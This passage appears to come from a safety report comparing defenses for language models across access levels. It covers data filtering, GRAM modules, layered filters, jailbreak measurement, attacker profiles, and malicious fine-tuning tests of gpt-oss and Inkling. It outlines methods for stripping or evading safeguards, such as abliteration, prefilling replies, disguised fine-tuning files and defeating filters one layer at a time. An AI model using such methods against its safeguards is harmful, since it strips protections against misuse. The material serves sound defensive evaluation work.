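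The attacker's fine-tuning settings also affect how durable a filter looks. *DETER* (2026) cites evidence that stronger fine-tuning can greatly reduce the durability reported for earlier defenses. It therefore tunes the attack and measures how much fine-tuning a defended model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one, which is close to the effort an attacker cares about. *DETER* also explores whether a developer could use the excluded text to make the model harder to train on the same subject, instead of just discarding it.

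### Working out what the filter removed

A model may be able to work out facts that a filter removed from its training data. Casper and colleagues describe research suggesting that language models can piece together general knowledge from scattered hints in their training data, and ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from text that passed the filter. *Deep Ignorance* can't answer this question, because its models were small, weren't trained as chatbots or agents, and were tested mostly on multiple-choice questions.

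O'Brien, the lead researcher, writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, that aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't hold up as models become more capable. He worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. He thinks an open-weight model would also have to be unable to reason about dangerous material that someone supplies, and that this requires new science, not just more of the known techniques.

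Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data should stay effective longer for biology than for hacking, because the missing knowledge is harder for a model to work out. A model can find a flaw in a program by reading the code, and can then run the program to check. But it can't deduce the result of a laboratory experiment by reasoning alone if the result depends on biological details that nobody has predicted.

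A second problem in cybersecurity is that attack and defense require overlapping knowledge, which also makes it hard for providers to filter requests. A model has to understand a flaw to repair it, so a filter strict enough to remove hacking knowledge might also remove much of what makes the model a good programmer. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open question.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro's reduced hacking ability

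Moonshot AI has tried to reduce hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model near the frontier. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage. As that training grew, the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier's summary of the announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), says Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in a general dataset used midway through training and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Before the open release, the company removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

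Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program with its normal protections switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results:

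| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the security data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%. But that 9.5-point loss was only about a sixth of the 57.2 points the unfiltered version had gained over Kimi K3. Most of the new hacking skill apparently came from general training in coding and long tasks, as the overlap between attack and defense would suggest.

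AsiaOne, Constantin and Maier all report the comparison, but none mentions an attempt to restore the lost skill by fine-tuning. The 81.0% is therefore best read as the minimum an attacker can expect. The skill may also be easier to restore than the biology knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*. By Maier's account, Moonshot removed data only from the later stages of training, so the released model probably keeps whatever Kimi K3 learned about security in its initial training.

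According to AsiaOne, Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower goal than making the model harmless. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model solves more of the tasks than K3.1 Pro, so an attacker who can choose between them loses little from the cuts. The comparison is still valuable because it gives the score with and without the defense, which few developers publish.

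### Modules that a developer can withhold

Filtering produces a single model with the same gaps in its knowledge for every user, so a developer that wants to sell a virology assistant to vetted laboratories and a safer model to everyone else would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). It stores what the model learns about each sensitive subject in a separate small part of the network, which the developer can later delete.

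GRAM adds several small modules to each layer of the model, next to a large core. A layer's output is

core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …,

where h is the layer's input and each m is 1 if the developer has switched that module on and 0 if not. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both help to predict the next token. The virology module always learns from the result, but the core learns from it only some of the time (half, in the main experiment), so most of the virology ends up in the module. On ordinary text, training sometimes switches on a random module as well, so that the core works with or without it.

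In a first test on children's stories, the researchers treated certain topics as the knowledge to remove. They scored each model by how much normal training it would take to predict text equally accurately. With a topic's module switched on, GRAM scored 0.95, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. With the module off, GRAM scored 0.61 on one topic, compared with 0.65 for filtering. These scores are well above zero, presumably because a model trained on many other stories can predict much of a new one.

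The more realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. One training run gave 16 possible models, one for each combination of modules. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary by Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, reports that deleting a module worked about as well as leaving its subject out of training. The gap between models with a module and models without it widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

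GRAM did far better than filtering when the researchers labeled only part of the sensitive text. This could be its main advantage in practice, because a developer sorting hundreds of millions of documents will always miss some.

After deleting a module, Roland and colleagues tried to restore the model's knowledge of the subject by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering and much better than unlearning. But the attack in *Deep Ignorance* used roughly 600 times as much text, and Roland and colleagues expect that a larger attack would recover some of the ability. They also measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could carry out a dangerous task.

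A developer could publish the core of such a model and keep the sensitive modules for vetted customers on its own servers. The modules would then be worth stealing, because a thief could attach one to the public core without any training. Each module is also small, with only 49 million parameters in the 800-million-parameter model. A filtered model has no such module to steal. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will.

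### Starting from a finished model

Filtering and GRAM both require training from the beginning, so they don't help a developer that already has an expensive model and wants to release it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* presents a method for finished mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small networks, called experts. The method tries to move the hazardous knowledge into particular experts, which the developer can then remove. According to Maier, Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model.

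A developer can also use unlearning to suppress a subject in one model, then train a new model from scratch to imitate it. Rathi and Radford describe a 2025 experiment in which Lee and colleagues did this, and the new model matched one trained only on harmless data. The new model learned from the old model's outputs without receiving its weights, where the suppressed knowledge remained. O'Brien and colleagues note that the models had at most 500 million parameters and that the attacks on them lasted no more than 500 steps. Training a second model by imitation also takes a lot of computation, so a developer with enough computing power might do better to filter the data and train again.

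## The defenses compared at each level of access

No defense protects a model well at all five levels of access. The table below rates how much work each defense adds on its own for a determined attacker who knows how it works. "Strong" means even experts usually need many hours to get past the defense. "Partial" means it adds substantial work, but a skilled attacker usually succeeds. "Little" means it adds minutes of work or a small one-time job. "None" means the attacker never encounters the defense or can leave it out. A dagger (†) marks ratings based on thin evidence, such as one or two small studies, or reasoning without a direct test.

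| Defense | Black-box | Grey-box | Hosted fine-tuning | Read-only white-box | Full weight access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Partial: stops direct requests, but a public prompt may beat it | Little: writing the reply's opening bypasses it | Little: a customer can train it away | Little: gradients help find a working prompt | Little: one edit removes it for good |
| Provider filters | Strong: experts need many hours on the best-defended subjects | Partial†: extra signals guide the search | Partial: a model can learn to answer in code | Partial†: help only if the provider runs the model | None: the attacker leaves them out |
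| Account controls | Partial†: bans make failures costly | Partial†: the attacker needs fewer failures | Partial†: the provider can withdraw the model | Little†: the attacker can search offline | None: the attacker needs no account |
| Activation-based defenses | Partial: weaker against fluent prompts | Little: an adaptive attack always beat circuit breakers | Partial†: probes can detect coded requests | Partial†: attacks succeed from 7% to 100% of the time | Little: retraining undoes them |
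| Fine-tuning safeguards | None: there is no training to check | None: there is no training to check | Partial: audits catch about half of disguised attacks | None: there is no training to check | None: the attacker trains elsewhere |
| Tamper-resistant training | Little†: targets retraining, not prompts | Little†: blocks some attacks on the reply's opening | Partial†: helps if the provider limits training | Little†: few direct tests | Little: longer training usually defeats it |
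| Unlearning | Partial: some jailbreaks recover the knowledge | Partial†: few direct tests | Little: even harmless training can restore the knowledge | Little†: the knowledge is often still in the weights | Little: brief retraining restores the knowledge |
| Data filtering | Partial: the attacker can supply missing facts | Partial†: the attacker can supply missing facts | Partial†: harmless training doesn't restore the knowledge | Partial†: gradients can't reveal facts the model never learned | Partial: retraining takes suitable data |

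The ratings are judgments about the better examples of each defense. Many filters are much weaker than the ones behind the single "strong" rating. The ratings for account controls come mostly from calculations about bans and rate limits rather than experiments.

### Defenses that help only at higher access

Fine-tuning safeguards do nothing until a customer can submit training data, and tamper-resistant training does little until someone retrains the model. A developer who tests only with prompts would see almost no benefit from either.

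Prompt tests can also rank two useful defenses in the wrong order. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breakers looked slightly better than data filtering until the researchers retrained the models.

A user's intent matters as well as their access. Hossain and colleagues tested an extension of circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the defended model's average harmfulness score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended one. After malicious attacks, both models scored 0.85, so the defense made no difference to the score. It could still help a company that adapts the model in good faith.

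### How layers combine

Suppose a hosted model has three layers of defense. Its refusals let through 20% of harmful attempts, a filter on requests lets through 10%, and a filter on replies lets through 10%. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.20 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, an attacker would need about 500 attempts per success. Account controls don't lower that rate, but they penalize failed attempts. If the provider bans an account after 50 failures, the attacker would need about ten accounts for each success.

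The multiplication works only if each rate describes one layer alone. A published attack success rate for a filter often includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying it by the refusal rate would count the refusals twice.

Layers also tend to share weaknesses, so an attempt that gets past one is more likely than average to get past the next. For two layers that let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attempts, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the combined share as

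p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the layers fail independently, and 1 if they fail on exactly the same attempts.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides a realistic value for ρ. Yang tested checks on actions that AI agents might take, including 560 that the checks should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these, and 5.2% got past both. If the judges' errors were independent, only 1.1% would have done so, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. With that correlation, the two filters in the example would let through 4.9% of attempts instead of 1%. If the refusals still failed independently of the filters, about 1% of attempts would get past all three layers, five times the original estimate. If the three layers' failures overlapped as much as possible, 10% would get through.

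Combining different kinds of checks can reduce this overlap. When Yang paired one of the judges with a fixed set of text patterns, both missed the same 1.3% of dangerous actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. But nobody in this test was trying to evade the checks, and an attacker who knows the patterns can avoid them. Even without such an attacker, the patterns missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a less familiar collection.

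Alotaibi and Ahmed did use adaptive attacks, on seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, older open-weight model. They first left out the strongest safeguard, a separate model trained to recognize harmful text. Attacking the other six one at a time suggested that 47% of harmful requests would get past all of them, but 57% did when they attacked the six together. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so adding the other five reduced that share by about 7 percentage points instead of the expected 17.

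Some requests were easy to get answered whichever safeguard was in place, and this accounted for 71% of the average correlation between the six safeguards. A different kind of filter may not help much with requests like these.

With the seventh safeguard added, 2% of requests got through, compared with 3% when that safeguard was used alone. A different attack beat it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. The full stack also refused 83% of harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, while the undefended model refused 8%. Extra layers can therefore make a model much less useful while adding very little protection.

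In the three-layer example, an attacker who can tell which layer blocked each attempt could get past the layers one at a time. That would take about 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 attempts instead of 500, if the method for passing each layer kept working while the attacker looked for a way past the next.

### CASCADE's test of combined defenses

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared combinations of 15 defenses against single-message black-box attacks. They started with 19 attacks and kept five that worked well on undefended models. They then dropped the defenses that damaged ordinary answers the most, tested the rest at each stage, and combined the best ones across stages.

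Each attack had a fixed budget of 5 to 80 attempts per harmful request, and one success was enough for the request to count as answered. The researchers recommended three combinations, based on 100 harmful requests to Vicuna and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5:

| Combination | Average cut in attack success | Loss of answer quality | Size of added models | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two request filters, a safety reminder in the prompt, three reply filters | 97.4% | 9.2% | 43.1 billion parameters | 2.16 seconds |
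| Two request filters, two reply filters | 94.6% | 7.8% | 35.1 billion parameters | 0.48 seconds |
| Two small request filters | 86.7% | 9.6% | 7.1 billion parameters | None |

The combinations also worked on two newer small models, cutting attack success by 85% to 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The two larger combinations wrongly refused 7% to 8% of harmless requests that sounded risky, and the smallest refused 1.2%.

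In the detailed results, adding reply filters to request filters made no measurable difference against one attack but helped against another. In the first case, an attack on Vicuna, the request filters let through 19% and the reply filters 56%. Together they would have let through about 11% if their failures were independent, but they let through 20%. Against the other attack, the same filters let through 48% and 11% separately and 4% together, slightly less than the roughly 5% expected under independence. These comparisons are rough because each request got many attempts, but they suggest that the correlation between two filters depends on the attack.

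Luo and Han chose attacks that worked against undefended models, so none was designed to beat these combinations. An attacker who knew about the filters would probably do better.

### What happens to the 0.2% after release

Suppose the company in the three-layer example releases its model's weights. Anyone with a copy can run it without either filter, which raises the share of successful attempts from 0.2% to 20%. One person can then remove the refusals and share the altered model, and nearly every attempt will succeed. The 0.2% rate is therefore no evidence of the released model's safety.

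Two hosted models that each let through 0.2% of jailbreak attempts could carry very different risks once their weights are released. If one was never trained on the dangerous material, an attacker who removed its refusals would still get poor answers, while the same attack on the other might produce expert help.

Releasing one model's weights can also weaken the defenses of other models, because attacks developed on those weights sometimes work even on unrelated models, according to research cited in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026). *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that an attacker can use a weaker open-weight model without safeguards and a stronger hosted model with them. Such an attacker could use the open model for the plainly harmful steps and ask the hosted one only for help that looks harmless.

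### Why success rates from different papers don't share a scale

The comparison table uses words instead of numbers because the studies measured different things. Some counted harmful answers, while others scored how harmful the answers were or tested the model's knowledge. Even papers that report an attack success rate may define it differently.

One difference is the number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a paper that reported 89% success for its new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 chances per request and the older one had a single chance. A request that works only 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts with probability

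1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to Llama-2-7B 50 times each, without a jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. A high success rate may therefore come more from repeated attempts than from a clever attack.

The requests differ too. One collection of supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the collection's ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that answered the other nine might look unsafe without having done anything clearly wrong.

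A third difference is the judge. If a judge catches a share t of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, a true success rate of α will appear on average as

t × α + f × (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

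Real judges can be much worse. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that three general-purpose language models caught between 6% and 65% of harmful replies, while a specialized classifier caught 97%. Adding harmless framing to a harmful reply changed the language models' verdicts 57% to 100% of the time. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), it is unclear whether newer attacks really succeed more often or are just better at exploiting the judge.

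Comparisons within one study are safer, as long as it uses the same requests, judge and number of attempts throughout. To allow more such comparisons across studies, Hong and colleagues propose in *SoK* that researchers record the attacker's budget, query limits and extra signals in a standard machine-readable format, so that others could test new defenses under the same conditions.

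## What to test before deciding on release

After choosing its test requests, judge and budget, a developer has to decide which attacker to imitate. The safest rule is to test against an attacker with the most access anyone is likely to gain during the model's life, whether the developer grants that access or someone steals it.

### Why the greatest access sets the test

Thinking Machines describes a path on which a company offers a model first to a limited group, then to the public under monitoring, then for fine-tuning, and eventually as open weights. A company that controls these steps can run new tests before each one. It loses that chance if someone steals the weights, and it can't take back weights it has released.

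Engineers design buildings to withstand loads several times greater than they expect. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) apply the same principle to language models by testing them with stronger attacks than a chatbot user could attempt.

The likelihood of theft depends on who wants the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) summarizes five levels of thief defined by the RAND Corporation, a US research organization. From least to most capable, they are amateurs; lone professionals; crime syndicates and insiders; ordinary operations by the most capable hacking institutions; and those institutions' top-priority operations. A lone professional might have a few weeks and up to $10,000. A developer whose security would stop everyone except the most capable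 institutions should still assume that a few governments could get full access to the weights.

Developers of powerful hosted models should run at least one test with the safeguards removed, even if they never plan a release, because someone could steal the weights. Google DeepMind reasonably argues in its safety policy, which Zhang quotes, that the groups that would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it. But a more capable thief could sell or publish the weights.

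Tests at lower levels of access are still necessary because most attackers will never have more than prompt access. An attack with more access can also miss a weakness that a simpler attack finds, as happened with the detector RTV.

### Describing the attacker

Two people with the same access can do very different things with it. Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers:

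| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Writes prompts | Extends what the field can do |
| Knowledge of the dangerous subject | None | Mastery |
| Organization | One person or a few | An institution of 100 or more |
| Equipment and facilities | Publicly available | Large and purpose-built |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months |

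Two attackers can both be "moderately capable" and still call for different tests. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalized microbiology researcher with a shared university laboratory, several months and less than $1,000. This researcher already knows the subject, so testers should check whether the model helps an expert plan. Another example is a criminal group of five with up to $1 million, which wants results within a week and knows little about its targets. For this group, testers should check whether the model speeds up research on a target.

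Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. The AI company Magic described the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other policies used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia didn't describe the attackers. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which make major open-weight models, had largely not produced such policies.

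Zhang's scheme has a weakness when applied to open-weight models, because it places abliteration in the second-highest tier of skill. That tier may fit the first person to remove a model's refusals, but a novice can then download the modified model. Testers should therefore assume that even the least skilled attacker has a model without refusals, and vary only the attacker's knowledge, money and time.

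### A test for each level of access

The budgets below are suggestions for a model near the frontier, and use Zhang's bands for money and time as a rough guide.

| Access level | What to test | Budget | Result that should count against release at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Refusals, filters and account controls together, against people and automated search | Up to $50,000 and a month per team | A universal jailbreak that costs less than a limit set in advance |
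| Grey-box | The same, with every signal and control that customers get | The same, plus computing for the search | The extra signals bring the cost below that limit |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Disguised training files, then the customized model behind its filters | Up to $50,000, spread over many training jobs | A harmful model passes the audit and its answers pass the filters |
| Read-only white-box | Gradient-guided and embedding attacks on the unchanged model | Up to $1 million and a month | Frequent success, unless further tests show that real users can't reproduce it |
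| Full weight access | Retraining, abliteration, and prompts that supply missing facts | $1 million to $10 million, over several months | The stripped model gives substantially more dangerous help than existing models |

The test in the last row measures what the model can do after an attacker removes its refusals, because longer training has defeated most published defenses. A developer may know that removing the refusals takes two days and still not know whether the resulting model could help someone build a weapon.

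Before they see any scores, developers should write down the attacker's profile and the result that would count. Zhang compares this to medical trials, in which researchers commit to an analysis in advance so that they can't choose a favorable one later.

### Tampering finds what prompts miss

Attackers can alter an open-weight model as well as prompt it, so testing only with prompts can badly underestimate its danger. When a tampering test reveals more dangerous ability than prompts did, its score is closer to the true worst case. For a hosted model, that score may also be at least as high as any prompt could reach, including prompts nobody has found. This isn't guaranteed, but Che and colleagues found some evidence that it is usually true.

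Researchers used eight methods to suppress biological knowledge in Llama-3-8B, producing 65 models, and attacked each model in eleven ways. Five of the attacks used prompts and six tampered with the weights or activations. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The researchers also tried a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of them weren't allowed to see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

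The version with circuit breakers shows how misleading it can be to test only with prompts. The original model scored 70% on the biology part of WMDP, and circuit breakers cut this to 26%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so a developer who tried nothing else would have thought the knowledge was almost gone. But tampering with the model raised the score to 66%.

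Tampering also took less compute. The fine-tuning attacks needed at most 16 passes forward and back through the model, while one gradient-guided prompt search needed between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes.

All 65 models came from the same small original model, so the pattern may not hold for other models. Success at tampering also poorly predicted how the models did on a different biology test from the Institute. Tampering may therefore stand in for prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it can't replace tests of other dangerous tasks.

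*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release. It also lists other changes to test, including editing, compressing and merging models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes malicious fine-tuning as essential to a worst-case assessment, but warns that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

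### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

The most detailed published test of this kind is OpenAI's, from August 2025. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the company tried to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker with strong technical skills, specialized data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

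The researchers first used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, rewarding it for complying. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, they trained the model to search the web while working on problems, because browsing had improved earlier models' scores on similar tests. They combined public and private biology data with exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill where the model was furthest behind experts.

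For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. The model had a command line, standard security tools and a web browser. They blocked sites that contained solutions.

They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The expert scores below come from the paper and from *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

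| Test | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge, multiple choice | Above a strong individual expert (63%), below the experts' consensus (80%) | One point ahead | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in published lab procedures | Below the median expert (42%) | Behind | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek |
| Mistakes in unpublished lab procedures | Below a strong expert (36.4%) | Behind | Clearly ahead of all three |
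| Long answers about biological threats | Above the experts (about 20%) | Behind | Too close to call |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | No expert score | Three points behind | Not compared |
| Break-ins to five simulated networks | No expert score | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The one-point lead over o3 means little, because the model card, which reports on a slightly later version of gpt-oss, shows o3 ahead on the same test. On four further biology tests run with SecureBio, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with browsing.

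The cybersecurity training barely helped. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals added nothing, and browsing found useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on a promising approach too early.

The researchers also estimated what an attacker could gain by trying repeatedly. They fitted the share of professional challenges solved within k attempts to

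1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for repeated mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a lower α means that extra attempts help less. By this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws could afford that many, but someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably couldn't.

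OpenAI concluded that even the fine-tuned model didn't reach High in either subject, and that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to what open-weight models already offered. It hadn't fine-tuned the rival models, so the comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's advance over them. But staying below o3 was only modestly reassuring in biology, because OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High.

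The test may also have underestimated what the model could do, because the researchers used fairly simple tools and little data, and didn't try adding back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

In tests, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without the same reduction in biology data. The reduction only halved the text from several biology datasets, which may be why it achieved so much less than the filter in *Deep Ignorance*.

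### Inkling with its refusals trained away

In 2026, Thinking Machines ran a simpler version of this test on Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. It fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons and hacking tasks. The altered models gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models could provide.

The company also tested the ordinary versions itself and gave four outside organizations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. None found that the models would pose meaningfully more real-world risk than existing open-weight models or that they had meaningfully weaker safeguards.

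Thinking Machines' fine-tuning removed refusals, but its account describes no attempt like OpenAI's to teach the models more about weapons or hacking. The test is therefore closer to what a hobbyist would do to uncensor a model than to what a well-funded group would do. That may be enough for Inkling, which the company says is not among the most capable models. But its account gives no scores, so readers can't tell how closely the altered versions matched the strongest open-weight models.

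### Measuring the safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published free software for measuring it. The toolkit removes refusals by fine-tuning or abliteration, then estimates effective dangerous capability as

E = A × C,

where A is the model's accuracy on WMDP and C is the share of openly dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is

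E(stripped model) − E(original model).

A model that knows a lot but always refuses has an E of zero, as does one that always complies but never gets anything right. Multiplying the published scores for biology gives these results for Meta's Llama 3 models:

| Parameters | E, original | E, after harmful fine-tuning | E, after abliteration | Largest safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
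| 3 billion | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 405 billion | 0.03 | 0.68 | Not tested | 0.65 |

The gap widens with size among the smaller models, but it is largest in the 8-billion-parameter model, so the researchers' conclusion that it widens as models grow doesn't hold for the whole table. The 70-billion-parameter model has a smaller gap partly because it already complied with 18% of dangerous requests before anyone altered it. The capability of the stripped models rises more steadily with size and is the better guide to the risk of a release.

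A small safety gap isn't necessarily good, because a developer could reduce the gap by weakening its model's refusals. Among Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the version with 1.5 billion parameters had a gap of only about 0.10 because it complied with 75% of the dangerous biology requests to begin with. The 72-billion-parameter version refused far more often and had a gap of about 0.65.

E is a rough measure in other ways too. WMDP is multiple choice, so a model with no relevant knowledge that always complied would still have an E of about 0.25. The accuracy and compliance scores also come from different questions. A model that picks the right option on a harmless question may be unable to write usable instructions for a dangerous task.

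The toolkit can also measure how much fine-tuning accidentally weakens a model's refusals. After fine-tuning on 1,000 conversations with only safe answers, the 8-billion-parameter Llama complied with 86% of the dangerous biology requests, up from almost none.

Fine-tuning usually lowered accuracy on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while abliteration barely affected it. A developer that tests only fine-tuning may so underestimate how useful a model would be with its safeguards removed. The toolkit can alter models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a single machine with eight data-center processors, so the researchers had to fine-tune the 405-billion-parameter Llama separately.

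### What a credible report discloses

A claim that a model stayed safe after fine-tuning means little unless readers can judge how hard the developer tried to make it dangerous. Small changes to an attack overturned early results for TAR and representation noising, and could overturn a developer's own results too. The table shows what OpenAI and Thinking Machines disclosed about these tests.

| What to disclose | Why it matters | gpt-oss | Inkling |
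|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and data used in the attack | A small attack may understate the danger | A budget of millions assumed, and data sources listed | Not given |
| Range of training settings | One bad setting can make an attack fail | Some tuning, but no range | Not given |
| Length of training | Longer training may recover more | Scores plotted during training, without a number of steps | Not given |
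| General ability retained | A ruined model looks harmless | Maintained on a science test | Not given |
| Attacks that need no training | They may be cheaper and do less damage | Repeated attempts and majority votes | Outside testing, with little detail |
| Outside testers' access | Testers can find only what their access allows | Private details of the method, and a fine-tuned model for SecureBio | Early access, of an unstated kind |

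Some details could help attackers, so a developer may have good reason to share exact settings only with outside reviewers. It can still publish the total cost, the number of settings tried and the best result.

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check its method: SecureBio, the evaluation organization METR, and the researcher Daniel Kang. The reviewers received a draft of the paper, unpublished details of the data and tests, and a one-hour session with the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked as highly urgent. In response, it added training data on laboratory mistakes and a new test whose questions weren't already online. It declined to rerun every test with a method that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little improvement.

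That review clearly improved the work, but checking a method on paper is different from attacking the model. Before an open-weight release, at least one outside group should be able to fine-tune the model, since anyone who downloads it will be able to do the same from the day of release. The developer can give the group a copy of the weights or an interface that keeps them on the developer's servers. The group also needs a version without refusals, enough time to try several methods, and permission to publish what it finds.

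### Weak attacks, old results and high costs

Developers have a reason not to test their own models too hard, since a frightening result could delay their product. Even an honest team may lack the skills of the best attackers. David Krueger, a machine learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A good result is therefore evidence about the attacks that testers tried, and it is more convincing when the testers are outsiders who would gain from finding a problem.

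In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found little sign that leading open-weight developers were testing whether their models' safeguards could be removed. Meta reported assessing weapons risks in its Llama models but didn't publish the methods or results, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations. As far as the researchers could tell, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tried to remove its models' safeguards before release, though the public would have learned more from even a mediocre test of this kind than from what the developers reported.

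Test results also go out of date. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 appeared while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss, so SecureBio's comparison with DeepSeek no longer covered the strongest open-weight rivals by the time of release. New rivals usually make a model look less dangerous by comparison, but better attack methods and tools can make the model itself more dangerous. Casper and colleagues add that different people often modify open-weight models in many stages, so the version in use may differ greatly from the one the developer tested.

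A developer should record when it ran its tests and repeat the most important ones when a much better attack or tool appears. If the results are bad, it can tighten access to a hosted model, but after an open release it can only warn people and help them prepare. This is a reason to leave a generous safety margin when deciding whether to release a model openly.

Requiring a multimillion-dollar test attack on every model would stop small developers from releasing harmless ones. It makes more sense to start with a cheap test and spend more only on models that come close to being dangerous. Abliteration and a short fine-tuning run can give a first estimate of what a model can do without its safeguards.

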